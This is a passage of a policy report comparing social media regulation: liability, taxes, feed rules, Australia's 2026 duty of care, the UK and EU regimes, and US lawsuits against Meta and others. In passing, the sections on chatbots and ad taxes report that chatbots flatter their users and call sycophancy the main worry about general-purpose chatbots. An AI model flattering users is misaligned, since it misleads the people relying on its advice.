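Exempting every small service would go too far. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), the UK government set no size threshold because it did not want to exempt small forums about suicide and self-harm. Duties should therefore depend on risk as well as size. The Australian review recommended this, considering both a service's number of users and features that make harm more likely.

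Australia's government expects its reforms to cost Australian businesses a combined average of A$1.408 million a year, which is a small sum. The figure probably leaves out most of what the largest platforms will spend, because they are foreign. It also leaves out the harm from overcautious moderation. Officials warned that even low-risk services might remove more posts than the law intends, which would hurt everyone who wanted to read or write them and be a problem for free speech.

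### Whether lawsuits would do better

A country can also let victims sue for the harm a platform causes, without telling the platform how to behave beforehand. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for choosing between this kind of liability and regulation. For social media, they point in different directions:

- Knowledge favours liability. Platforms understand their products better than regulators do, and the threat of lawsuits lets them decide which precautions are worthwhile.
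- The ability to pay depends on the platform. Meta could afford large damages, but a small forum would go bankrupt, so the threat of a lawsuit does less to make it careful.
- The chance that victims will sue favours regulation. Someone attacked in the street can rarely show which posts influenced the attacker, let alone that a ranking system promoted them.
- Administrative costs favour liability for safe services. They would seldom face a lawsuit, whereas regulation costs them something every year.

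Victims' difficulty in suing seems the most important of these for harm to outsiders, because that harm is often spread over many people and hard to trace. Lawsuits are more likely to succeed when someone suffers severe harm and the records of what they saw survive. Meta has agreed to a settlement in the United States.

Governments can use both liability and regulation, as Shavell showed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In an invented example based on his model, four low-risk platforms could each do $4 million of harm, and one high-risk platform could do $64 million. If a platform spends *x* million dollars on precautions, its chance of doing the harm is 1/(1 + *x*). Spending $1 million halves the chance, and spending $3 million cuts it to a quarter.

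The regulator knows these figures but not which platform is which, so it has to set the same standard for all five. Victims manage to sue in only a quarter of cases, so companies that face lawsuits alone act as if the harm were a quarter of its real size. The total in this table is what the five platforms spend on precautions plus the harm they can be expected to do, in millions of dollars:

| Policy | Each low-risk platform spends | The high-risk platform spends | Total cost |
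|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal precautions | 1 | 7 | 27 |
| Best uniform standard, no lawsuits | 3 | 3 | 35 |
| Lawsuits only | 0 | 3 | 35 |
| Lawsuits and a standard of 1 | 1 | 3 | 31 |

A uniform standard of 3 is too strict for the low-risk platforms and too lax for the high-risk one. Lawsuits alone give the low-risk platforms no reason to take precautions. Combining the standard with lawsuits costs less than using either alone, and the standard can be lower because the threat of lawsuits already makes the high-risk platform spend more. In Shavell's model, this advantage disappears if lawsuits hardly affect companies' behaviour because victims rarely sue or companies have little money.

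The example supports a modest legal minimum that still allows lawsuits. If the law protected every compliant platform from lawsuits, the high-risk platform would spend only 1.

### Taxing harm, attention or advertising

Economists' usual remedy for an externality is a tax equal to the harm. A factory that pays for the damage its smoke does will cut the smoke whenever that is cheaper than paying. Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that a government setting the tax needs to know only the expected harm, whereas a regulator setting a standard also needs to know what precautions cost. A tax also discourages the activity itself, while a safety rule usually affects only how carefully a company carries it out.

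But taxing harm requires measuring it, and nobody can do that well for social media, so the proposals tax something else. Belgroun and colleagues want to tax the capture of attention, which would give platforms a reason to drop compulsive features while leaving users free to choose. But an hour of cooking videos takes as much attention as an hour of insults, so a tax on time would discourage both equally.

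*Platform-Driven Hate Speech* (Solferino, 2026) models a tax tied more closely to the harm, based on how strongly a platform's algorithm amplifies hate speech. In simulations, the best tax reduces both hate speech and the number of victims. However, the model includes only one platform, and a government would need to measure amplification reliably before it could charge the tax. If it could do that, it could also enforce an outcome standard.

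Even a tax equal to the harm may fail when platforms compete. Suppose the two invented platforms are both unrestrained and earn 110 each, and the government then taxes each unrestrained platform 30, the amount of harm it does. If its rival is restrained, a platform earns 100 with restraint and 120 − 30 = 90 without it, so it chooses restraint. If its rival is unrestrained, it earns 70 with restraint and 110 − 30 = 80 without it, so it stays unrestrained. Both platforms could therefore carry on as before and pay the tax. A tax above 40 would make restraint the better choice in either case, but the government would have to know a good deal about the companies' profits to set it. A legal minimum avoids this problem by requiring restraint from both.

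Advertising revenue is much easier to measure than harm. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson propose a 50% tax on a company's annual digital ad revenue above $500 million, initially on revenue from the United States. They want to push companies towards subscriptions. A platform with $2.5 billion in American ad revenue would pay $1 billion. Under an earlier proposal by the economist Paul Romer, the same platform would pay nothing, because his tax starts at $5 billion. His rates rise in steps to encourage the largest companies to break up.

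A tax on revenue doesn't directly change which posts a platform wants to promote. In the earlier example, a user brings in $5 a month with a calm feed and $6 with a hostile one. A 50% tax leaves the platform with $2.50 or $3, so the hostile feed still earns it more. The tax has to work by making the company give up ads. That might improve the feed, but many people would rather see ads than pay, and subscriptions haven't stopped chatbots from flattering their users.

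*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2024) offers another reason for an ad tax. In its model, some people overestimate how informative digital ads are and buy too much of what the ads promote. Their demand raises the price for everyone else, and competition doesn't solve the problem. A tax can help in that case, but as a remedy for misleading ads, not for hostile posts.

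### Disclosure, user choice and antitrust

Belgroun and colleagues describe three approaches to compulsive features, using the endless feed as an example. A government can require platforms to tell users how endless feeds affect them, ban the feeds, or require platforms to turn them off by default and let users turn them back on. The ban and the default are both design rules, so only the information requirement is an alternative to a legal minimum for design.

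Information alone often does little. Belgroun's team point to research on smoking, where warnings had limited effects by themselves but may have made other policies work better. Information also doesn't help people harmed by someone else's feed. On social media, it may be most useful to researchers. For example, they used X's published weights to work out how much a predicted reply counted.

Letting users choose their feeds is more promising for people who dislike the one they have. A bill Australia published in September 2026 would let people decide whether algorithmic recommendations appear in their feeds, according to MLex (2026). Giving users this choice allows for differences in taste and doesn't require the regulator to know which feed is best. But choosing your own feed doesn't protect you from an attacker who has chosen a hostile one, and people with poor self-control may turn the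 recommendations back on.

Antitrust law addresses a company's market power, and its effect on engagement incentives is uncertain. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that if Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became separate companies with the same business model, they would keep doing the same kinds of harm. The separate companies could even compete harder for attention. Breaking up a company might still help where users would move to a safer rival, so antitrust could complement a legal minimum without replacing it.

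A legal minimum therefore has the clearest advantage over these policies when a platform harms people who don't use it. For harm to users, a good default that they are truly free to change might achieve most of the same benefit with less risk of error.

### Would a mandatory chronological feed qualify?

The simplest rule would require every feed to be reverse-chronological. It would be easy to understand and check, and small services could comply without hiring anyone. It would also stop feeds from ranking posts higher because they are predicted to get replies.

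But it would guarantee a method without guaranteeing any particular level of protection. In the studies from 2020 to 2024, reverse-chronological feeds contained less hostility than ranked ones, but Facebook's chronological feed had more content from untrustworthy sources than its ranked feed. Removing the ranking did not measurably change users' attitudes on Facebook or X.

A rule requiring platforms to show the newest posts first would also ban improvements to feeds. Researchers made people slightly warmer towards the opposing party by moving hostile posts down their X feeds, which the rule would prohibit. Accounts that post constantly would take up more of the feed. TikTok would have to become a different product, because most people use it to watch videos from strangers. The rule wouldn't apply to chatbots, which have no posts to put in order.

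Requiring a chronological feed for every user is therefore a poor minimum standard, because it would make the feed much worse for people who like recommendations and its benefits are too uncertain. A rule that every platform must offer one is easier to defend, since it lets every user opt out of engagement-based ranking. Some X users had already chosen a chronological feed in 2023, so there is demand for one, but the rule would do little for people who keep the ranked feed or for people who don't use the platform.

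A regulator could instead use the chronological feed as a baseline. Suppose 4% of the posts in a 15-year-old's chronological feed would be hostile, but the platform's ranking raises the share to 7%. An outcome standard could require the platform to bring it back to 4% by any method. The platform could keep its recommendations, and the regulator wouldn't need to understand the ranking code. The regulator and the platform would still need to agree on what counts as hostile. The baseline would also work least well for a teenager who follows mostly hostile accounts, because the chronological feed would already be full of hostile posts.

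## Duties set by regulators in Australia, the UK and the EU

Australia, the UK and the EU all have laws that require platforms to reduce certain risks. Each law sets a broad duty rather than a numerical limit, such as 4% of a teenager's feed, and a regulator or a court decides whether a platform has done enough.

| | Australia | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the platform must do | Take appropriate action to protect people from seriously harmful material and conduct | Assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and from content that harms children | If very large, also assess and reduce risks to society, such as risks to elections |
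| Who decides what is enough | The eSafety Commissioner and the courts | Ofcom, mainly through codes of practice | The European Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
| Usual evidence of a breach | Poor risk assessments, or harm the platform could have foreseen and reduced | A missing code measure with no adequate substitute | Poor risk assessments, or measures that don't work |
| Maximum fine | A$109 million or 5% of global revenue | £18 million or 10% of global revenue | 6% of global revenue |
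| Can users sue over a breach? | Yes | The Act gives no general right to | Yes, under national rules on compensation |

The UK and EU laws are already in force. Australia passed its law on 25 November 2026, and it takes effect in about a year.

### Australia's earlier expectations

Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations, introduced in 2022, described what the government wanted online services to do, such as taking reasonable steps to keep users safe. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, could order a company to report on how it was meeting the expectations. A company could be penalised for ignoring the order, but not for truthfully reporting that it was doing very little.

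In February 2023, for example, the Commissioner asked Twitter how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. In October, the Commissioner fined the company, by then called X, A$610,500 for leaving some of the questions unanswered. The Expectations gave the Commissioner no power to fine X for failing to protect children adequately.

Delia Rickard, a former consumer regulator, completed the statutory review of Australia's online safety law in October 2024. According to the Office of Impact Analysis, she found that removing harmful material piece by piece did not address features such as recommendation algorithms, which can spread that material widely. She also argued that market forces alone did not make safety a priority, and that a duty of care would counteract companies' commercial incentive to maximize engagement.

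The review went further, calling this kind of duty the only way to achieve lasting improvements. That was a strong claim in 2024, when the EU's duties had applied to the largest platforms for little more than a year and the UK's main safety duties had not started. The argument therefore relied on companies' incentives rather than on any measured fall in harm.

### How the 2026 Act passed

The Australian government published a draft of its online safety bill in September 2026. The lower house passed the bill in October with 23 amendments (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). The governing Labor Party had no majority in the Senate and the conservative opposition was against the bill, so the government needed the Greens' votes to pass it.

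In return for their votes, the Greens got a right for Australians to sue platforms, an outside body to handle complaints, and much larger fines. The Senate then passed the bill by 36 votes to 23, and the lower house approved it by 97 to 43, as ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reported.

Opposition leader Angus Taylor, who calls the law a threat to free speech, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The duty starts in late 2027, so a company might reasonably put off an expensive redesign until after the election.

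### What the duty covers

Services must "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment", according to the law as quoted in Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). To prove a breach, the regulator therefore has to show that a platform should have done more, not just that a user saw something harmful.

What counts as appropriate is less clear. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined complaints about the standard's clarity, and the role of privacy and cost in applying it. Companies may not know exactly what the minimum standard requires until the Commissioner issues guidance and courts decide some cases.

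The harms are more specific. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) described the lists in the bill a week before it passed:

- "Seriously harmful" material and conduct includes child sexual abuse material, fake nude images, intimate images shared without consent, and encouragement of violence, self-harm or terrorism.
- Material and conduct harmful to children also includes pornography, bullying, harassment, abuse, and the promotion of hostile attitudes towards women. A final category covers anything else that may cause serious harm to children.
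- Excluded material, which platforms have no duty to suppress, includes journalism, entertainment, academic research, and information about public health.

The September draft would have let the communications minister add harms to the lists by regulation. The government removed that power after a public backlash, so Parliament now has to amend the law to add a harm, unless the broad category for children already covers it. This makes the law more predictable but slower to change. The final deal with the Greens also tightened the definition of content that promotes hatred of women.

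These lists cover only part of what engagement-based ranking promotes. For example, a feed might show an adult a long series of insulting political quarrels because the software predicts that the adult will reply. Unless the posts encourage violence or fall into another listed category, the platform probably has no duty to show fewer of them. The platform might breach its duty if it showed the same feed to a 15-year-old, because the children's list includes abuse and harassment.

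The duty applies to games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media. Low-risk small businesses are exempt. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that communications minister Anika Wells gave a café's website as an example. A volunteer forum would also have to be low-risk to be exempt, so a small forum that encourages self-harm should not qualify.

### Risk assessments and design

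Services must assess their risks every year, including those from addictive features. Stan gives endless scrolling and popularity meters as examples. The law therefore covers the product itself, so a platform that removes every illegal post may still not have met its duties.

Under a ban on autoplay, the regulator specifies the fix, but after a risk assessment, the platform chooses it. A platform that concludes endless scrolling is a serious risk for teenagers at night might turn it off after 10 p.m., or might instead add a reminder that users can dismiss with one tap. The Commissioner would then have to decide whether the reminder was appropriate action.

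To make that decision, the regulator needs more than the company's own evidence. The Senate committee's report describes transparency measures, investigative powers, data access schemes for researchers, and "sock puppet identities" (fake accounts). An investigator could register two accounts as 14-year-olds, use one to pause on every video about dieting, and compare the two feeds a week later. This would show what the software recommends to a child with a particular interest, but the regulator would need the platform's own data to learn how many real children behave that way.

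### Turning off the algorithm

Social media platforms must also give users an easy-to-find switch that turns off algorithmic feeds. Leaving the choice to users avoids most of the problems with forcing everyone onto a reverse-chronological feed.

Since 2023, the EU has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta had to let Dutch users choose such a feed easily, and that Facebook and Instagram had to remember the choice. The apps had been returning users to the profiled feed.

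Suppose 30% of users switch the algorithm off, and the app turns it back on every time they reopen it. If half of the remaining group stop switching it off each day, fewer than 1% of all users still do so after five days (30% × 0.5⁵ = 0.9%). A regulator that checked only whether the switch existed would miss this decline.

Even a working option to turn off a platform's algorithm may have modest effects. People who turned off X's algorithm in 2023 used the platform slightly less, but their attitudes and wellbeing did not measurably change.

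### Chatbots and children

AI chatbots will be barred from building emotional intimacy with children, according to Stan. This rule is stronger than the one for feeds because it targets what companion apps sell, while a platform that has an addictive feed feature must assess it but may be able to keep it.

The rule will be hard to apply in borderline cases. A chatbot that tells a 13-year-old "I'd be so lonely without you" clearly breaks it, but one that comforts the same child after a bad day at school and remembers the conversation the next evening may or may not. A company that wants to avoid any risk could make its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings, which might leave some children with nobody to talk to about theirs.

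The company also has to know who is a child. The Senate committee's report discusses age checks and their risks to privacy and access to lawful services. A chatbot could ask every user for proof of age, or estimate age from how someone writes, but it would sometimes treat adults as children and children as adults.

Adults get less protection. The ban on emotional intimacy doesn't apply to them, though a companion app that makes adults feel guilty for saying goodbye might have to assess this tactic as an addictive feature. The Act seems largely not to cover ordinary sycophancy, the main worry about general-purpose chatbots. For example, flattering advice about a quarrel with a partner is not on the list of serious harms.

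### Why the size of the fine matters

The government originally proposed a maximum fine of A$109 million, or about US$72 million. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about US$200 billion, or roughly US$72 million every three hours.

Hiding toxic posts in the 2022 experiment cost Facebook about US$5.60 per user per year at American prices, which gives a rough idea of what safety might cost a platform. If 15 million Australians responded the same way, Facebook would lose US$84 million a year. The Act doesn't require platforms to hide all toxic posts, and the participants were unusually heavy desktop users. But if a safety measure did cost that much, a company that cared only about profit would pay the original maximum fine once a year rather than adopt it.

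Under the final law, the maximum fine is 5% of global revenue, or about US$10 billion for Meta. Courts rarely impose the maximum, and Wells noted that European courts tend to award only part of it. If Meta expected a 10% chance each year of a fine one-tenth of the maximum, the average cost would be US$100 million a year, so the safety measure at US$84 million would be worth adopting.

Wells pointed out that 5% lies between Canada's 3% and the EU's 6%. The percentage applies to global revenue, which gives the regulator much more leverage than a share of Australian revenue would, because Australia is a small part of most platforms' business. But a company that expected a large fine might withdraw a feature or a whole service from Australia. Wells seems to see the limits of acting alone. In October she called for a coalition of countries to pressure technology companies, according to The Straits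 Times' *Australia seeks global alliance to fight Big Tech on child harms* (2026).

### The right to sue

Individuals and groups will be able to claim damages when a platform breaches its duty. In *Digital duty of care laws*, Taylor (2026) mentions recognised psychological harm from addictive features or harmful content as a possible basis for claims. Before the deal with the Greens, the government planned to rely on the Commissioner to enforce the duty.

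Law lecturer Tina Popa said in an RMIT University press release, quoted by So, that the original plan aimed to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated way to seek compensation after it happened. She also thinks regulators' fines may not be enough to change how the largest companies behave. Lawsuits could help most when the Commissioner lacks the staff or political support to act.

Combining a legal minimum with lawsuits resembles the policy that did best in the example based on Shavell's model. In the model, though, a platform can be liable for harm even if it has met the standard, so a risky platform has a reason to exceed it. The new Australian right applies to breaches of the duty, so it mainly adds pressure to meet the minimum. But "appropriate action" is flexible, so a court could expect much more from a platform with 10 million teenage users than from a small forum, which would also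 give riskier platforms a reason to do more.

Winning a case may still be difficult. Someone who developed an eating disorder would probably have to show what the platform recommended, that it should have acted differently, and that the recommendations contributed to the illness. The platform holds most of the records. People who bring a group claim can share the cost of experts, and the new complaints body should be quicker for people who mainly want a problem fixed.

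In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) object that a private right to sue leads to frivolous lawsuits, and that the bill's definitions are too broad for companies to know how to comply. The two problems can make each other worse, because people are more likely to test a vague duty in court. Australian courts usually make the loser pay much of the winner's legal costs, which discourages weak claims but also deters people with good claims who can't afford to lose.

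### What starts when

The Expectations and the industry codes and standards remain in force until the duty replaces them. The September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), set the duty to start 12 months after royal assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law. Stan also reports a one-year wait for the final version.

In the draft, new powers to remove material would start the day after assent. The Commissioner could order app stores and search engines to remove "nudify" apps, or links to them, within 24 hours. These apps generate fake nude images of real people. Victims of online abuse normally have to complain to the platform before the Commissioner can step in, and the draft cut the wait after a complaint from 48 hours to 24. The Commissioner could act without a complaint to the platform if the platform had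 no working complaints system, or if someone had reposted the same material within six months.

These powers still deal with harm after it has happened. They are needed because no duty will prevent every abusive post, and a victim wants the image removed whether or not the platform's risk assessment was adequate.

### What Australia expects the law to cost

The government's estimate of A$1.408 million a year for Australian businesses seems even less reliable. *Certification as Impact Analysis Equivalent* (Mackay, 2026), a letter from a senior official in the communications department, assigns the full amount to businesses and nothing to community organisations or individuals. The letter dates from February 2026, seven months before the draft bill and nine months before the deal with the Greens, so the estimate can't reflect the cost of defending lawsuits under the new right to sue.

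The department also used Rickard's review in place of a separate impact analysis. The Office of Impact Analysis checked whether the review was relevant and covered the required questions, but it doesn't assess the quality of documents used in this way.

The Office of Impact Analysis reported an estimate of A$6.1 million a year for Australia's original online safety Act, more than four times the estimate above. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The Online Safety Act* (2024) put the net cost to business at £280 million a year in 2019 prices. That is about £4 per UK resident, compared with about five Australian cents per Australian under the lower Australian estimate.

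Some of the gap is reasonable. Australian companies already had to follow industry codes, so the new estimate counts only the extra cost, and many large services had already prepared for similar laws overseas. But a difference this large suggests the two governments counted different things, so the Australian figure is weak evidence that the duty will be cheap.

### Risks to society

Australia's duty protects people from harmful material and conduct. UTS (2026), a University of Technology Sydney commentary on the September draft, objected that the duty leaves out risks to democracy, elections, media freedom and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. The EU's law covers all of these. The commentary described a broader Australian duty as very unlikely, because conservative parties were already attacking the narrow one on free speech grounds.

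The amended bill kept the same focus on harmful material and conduct, so the criticism probably applies to the final Act too. A platform would not seem to breach the Act if its ranking made millions of people slightly more hostile to the opposing political party, or if its owner adjusted the feed to favour a candidate.

There are good reasons to leave these risks out of the duty. The experiments found small or no effects on hostility between parties, and a regulator would struggle to say how much political content is too much. A government that can punish a platform for harming democracy could also misuse that power against its critics. But leaving the risks out entirely means that platforms don't have to study them. Parliament could have required the largest platforms to assess these risks and publish the results without giving the Commissioner any power over how they respond.

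### The UK's codes of practice

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 aims to make services "safe by design", with more protection for children than for adults. Platforms must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Services that children are likely to use must do the same for legal content that harms children, such as posts that promote eating disorders. The illegal content duties took effect in March 2025 and the children's duties in July 2025.

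Ofcom turns these duties into codes of practice that list specific measures. The law treats a platform that adopts all the measures recommended for it as having met the duty, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. A platform may use another method, but it must keep a record of how that method meets the duty.

Two of the measures concern ranking directly:

- Some platforms already test changes to their recommendations on users. If they are at risk of certain kinds of illegal content, they should also measure whether a change would lead people to see more of it.
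- Platforms that recommend content, and have a medium or high risk of showing children harmful content, should keep the worst of it, such as posts encouraging suicide, out of children's feeds.

The testing measure adds little work, because the platform is already running the experiment and only has to record another result. If Facebook had faced a similar rule for toxic posts, it might have noticed the problem with angry reactions sooner. But the British measure covers illegal content, so it would not apply to most insulting posts, which are legal.

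Campaigners such as the Online Safety Act Network complain that the codes are too narrow for a law meant to deliver safety by design. Many measures concern moderation, reporting and complaints, which matter only once harmful content is on the platform. The safe harbour makes this worse, because a company that adopts every measure Ofcom lists is treated as compliant even if it ignores a risk that its own assessment found and none of the measures address.

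Ofcom replies that the codes are a starting point. It must show with evidence that each measure is proportionate, and it can add measures as the evidence improves. In June 2025 it proposed several more. One would act before a post spreads, by keeping possibly illegal posts out of recommendations until a moderator has checked them.

A list of measures gives companies certainty and is easy to check, whereas Australian companies will have to guess what a court would consider appropriate. But a regulator that needs evidence for every measure will tend to recommend what some platforms already do, since that is where the evidence comes from, so its codes will usually lag behind new designs. In her review, Rickard said Australia should avoid safe harbours, so any codes there should guide companies without automatically protecting those that comply.

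The UK Act also covers only some chatbots. It applies to those that let users share content with each other, search several websites or can produce pornography. Chatbots that only hold private text conversations, as many companion apps do, can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap. A consultation that spring asked about restricting endless scrolling and autoplay for children, and in July the government set out plans on both chatbots and addictive features. If the plans become law, they will add design rules to a system that has so far concentrated on content.

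### The EU's systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act, which Parliament and member states adopted in 2022, has its strictest rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 34, they must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The article names four groups:

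- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, to children, to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and from gender-based violence

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, which can include changing the ranking system or the app's design. Independent auditors check the platform's compliance each year, and the European Commission can investigate and impose fines. The platform chooses and pays its auditors, which gives them some reason to be lenient.

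The EU's Digital Services Act is the only one of the three laws whose duty clearly covers the effects of engagement-based ranking on politics. In practice, the Commission has found it easier to act on narrower problems that can be proved without measuring harm to public debate. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data.

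### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission's quickest result on addictive design came from TikTok Lite, a version of the app that let users earn points for watching videos and liking posts, then exchange them for rewards such as gift cards. TikTok launched it in France and Spain in 2024 without first assessing the risks. The Commission opened a case that April and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU, which closed the case after 105 days.

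The case against the main TikTok app has been much slower. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and published preliminary findings in February 2026, objecting to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The Commission said that TikTok had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss.

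The Commission suggested that TikTok gradually turn off endless scrolling, add effective breaks and change its recommendations. TikTok rejected the findings, which are preliminary. The company can contest them or offer changes before the Commission decides.

The Commission argued that TikTok had overlooked obvious warning signs and relied on remedies that didn't work. It did not try to prove how much anxiety or lost sleep the company had caused, which would have been nearly impossible. Allcott and colleagues' experiment supports part of the Commission's argument. Participants cut their use by 16% with limits that took effect only the next day, whereas someone acting on impulse can dismiss a reminder immediately.

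A case like this can show that a platform did too little without showing that the proposed remedy would help. Nobody has shown that turning off endless scrolling on TikTok would improve teenagers' mental health. The Commission could ask TikTok to test several versions on random groups of users and keep the one that most reduces late-night use, provided its side effects are no worse.

In May 2024 the Commission opened a similar case against Meta. It suspected that the design of Facebook and Instagram might encourage addictive behaviour in children and draw them into "rabbit holes" of increasingly similar content. Both cases concern individual wellbeing, especially children's, more than outrage or polarization.

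The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. It would update consumer law to deal with addictive design, manipulative interfaces and some kinds of personalization. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which often takes a year or two. As consumer law, the Act could cover smaller apps and games that are exempt from the systemic-risk duties. It could also set a simple rule for autoplay, replacing a two-year argument about whether autoplay is a systemic risk.

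### Whether the laws have reduced harm

Australia's duty has not started, so it has no results. A separate law banning social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025, and platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. This figure measures what platforms did, which is easily mistaken for success. It does not measure whether teenagers were happier or how many had opened new accounts with a false age.

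In the UK, the clearest changes came after age checks for pornography became compulsory in July 2025. Ofcom reported that visits to pornography sites fell by about a third in the following months. Use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a British user appear to be in another country, more than doubled at first and then fell back. Part of the fall in visits was therefore probably due to people hiding their location, and part to adults who didn't want to prove their age. The figures don't show how many children stopped seeing pornography.

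Ofcom has also opened investigations and fined several services, mostly small ones. Like the EU's risk assessments and audits, these actions measure compliance. They show that the laws have made companies act, which the Australian Expectations often did not. The TikTok Lite case is better evidence of a change for users, because TikTok withdrew from the EU a feature that paid people for their attention. But nobody has published an estimate of how much time or sleep its users gained.

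The best evidence that this kind of regulation can reduce offline harm is still the small fall in anti-refugee crimes under Germany's older, narrower law on hateful posts. Researchers could detect the fall because exposure to far-right social media varied between towns and the police recorded the crimes. They will find it much harder to evaluate a duty that covers a whole country from the same day and aims to prevent harms, such as anxiety, that nobody records consistently.

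## Lawsuits, settlements and bills in the United States

The United States has no federal law that requires platforms to reduce the risks their feeds create, though Congress has passed narrower laws. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) restricts what companies can do with data from children under 13, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent. Most of the pressure to redesign feeds has come from lawsuits.

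Courts can set a safety standard without a statute that specifies one. Negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care not to injure people, and a jury decides afterwards whether it did. The verdict binds only that company, but competitors can use it to guess what the next jury will do. A judge can also order a company to change its product, or the two sides can agree on rules in a settlement and ask a court to enforce them, as Meta and most states did in August 2026.

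### Section 230 and claims about design

For years, such claims rarely reached a jury because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what other people post. Someone who is libelled on Facebook can sue the author of the post, but not Facebook. The protection covers editorial decisions, such as whether to publish a post.

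Plaintiffs try to get past Section 230 by suing over a product's features rather than users' posts. An early success was *Lemmon v. Snap*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2021. Snapchat had a filter that displayed how fast the user was moving, and the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed crash argued that it encouraged reckless driving. The court let the case proceed because Snap had designed the filter itself and the claim didn't depend on anything another user had posted.

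This argument works less well for ranking systems because their purpose is to choose posts, whereas a missing parental control is the same defect whatever the posts contain. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases in Oakland, California, considered each alleged defect separately. She allowed claims about weak age checks and the lack of parental controls and tools for limiting one's own use. She held that Section 230 blocked design claims about endless feeds, engagement-based algorithms and the lack of default time limits, because fixing those would require platforms to change how they publish other people's posts.

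Appeals courts also disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In 2024, one treated TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous stunt to a ten-year-old as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. Others have treated recommendations as ordinary publishing. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in 2023 but left it open.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for a young woman's depression and anxiety and ordered them to pay a combined $6 million. It was the first trial over an individual's claims against the two companies, according to Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026). The woman, who was 20, said more than a decade of nonstop use had caused her illness. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social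 Media Claims* (2026) calls the verdict the first successful test of the argument that the apps' design caused the harm.

The verdict is consistent with the experiments that found small average effects, because these designs could badly affect only a few people. But it is weak evidence of how often they cause depression, because nobody can observe how her adolescence would have gone without Instagram.

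The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A higher court could still decide that Section 230 should have blocked the case.

Meta takes in $6 million about every 16 minutes, so the verdict matters more as a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth. Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok face more than 3,000 injury claims from individuals and families, and about 1,300 from school districts. If 3,000 claims each ended in a $6 million award, the total would be $18 billion. Many would probably fail or settle for less, but the companies can't ignore the possibility of a total that large.

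Meta joined the other three companies in May 2026 in settling the first federal case brought by a school district before it reached a jury, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group. The next case, brought by schools in Tucson, Arizona, is due to go to trial in January 2027.

### New Mexico and the polluting factory

New Mexico sued Meta on its own. State investigators, posing as children, had set up accounts to see what they would be exposed to on Meta's platforms. In March 2026, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for misleading consumers about the platforms' safety.

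The second phase, held without a jury, concerned public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as the right to clean air. On 6 August the judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance and likened the company to a polluting factory. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for abatement, which is meant to repair the damage rather than punish the company. He also ordered changes to the platforms, including time limits and restrictions on notifications for young users. Meta has said it will appeal.

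Nuisance law fits harm to non-users better than most product claims do, because it doesn't require the people harmed to have used the product. However, New Mexico's case concerned young people who used Meta's apps, so it doesn't show that a state could use the same law on behalf of refugees whose attackers read hateful posts.

### The states' case against Meta

The largest case began on 24 October 2023, when a group of states sued Meta in federal court. All 29 states in the case accused it of collecting data from children under 13 in violation of COPPA. Four of them (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) also took consumer protection claims to trial, accusing Meta of designing its apps to encourage compulsive use and of misleading people about the risks.

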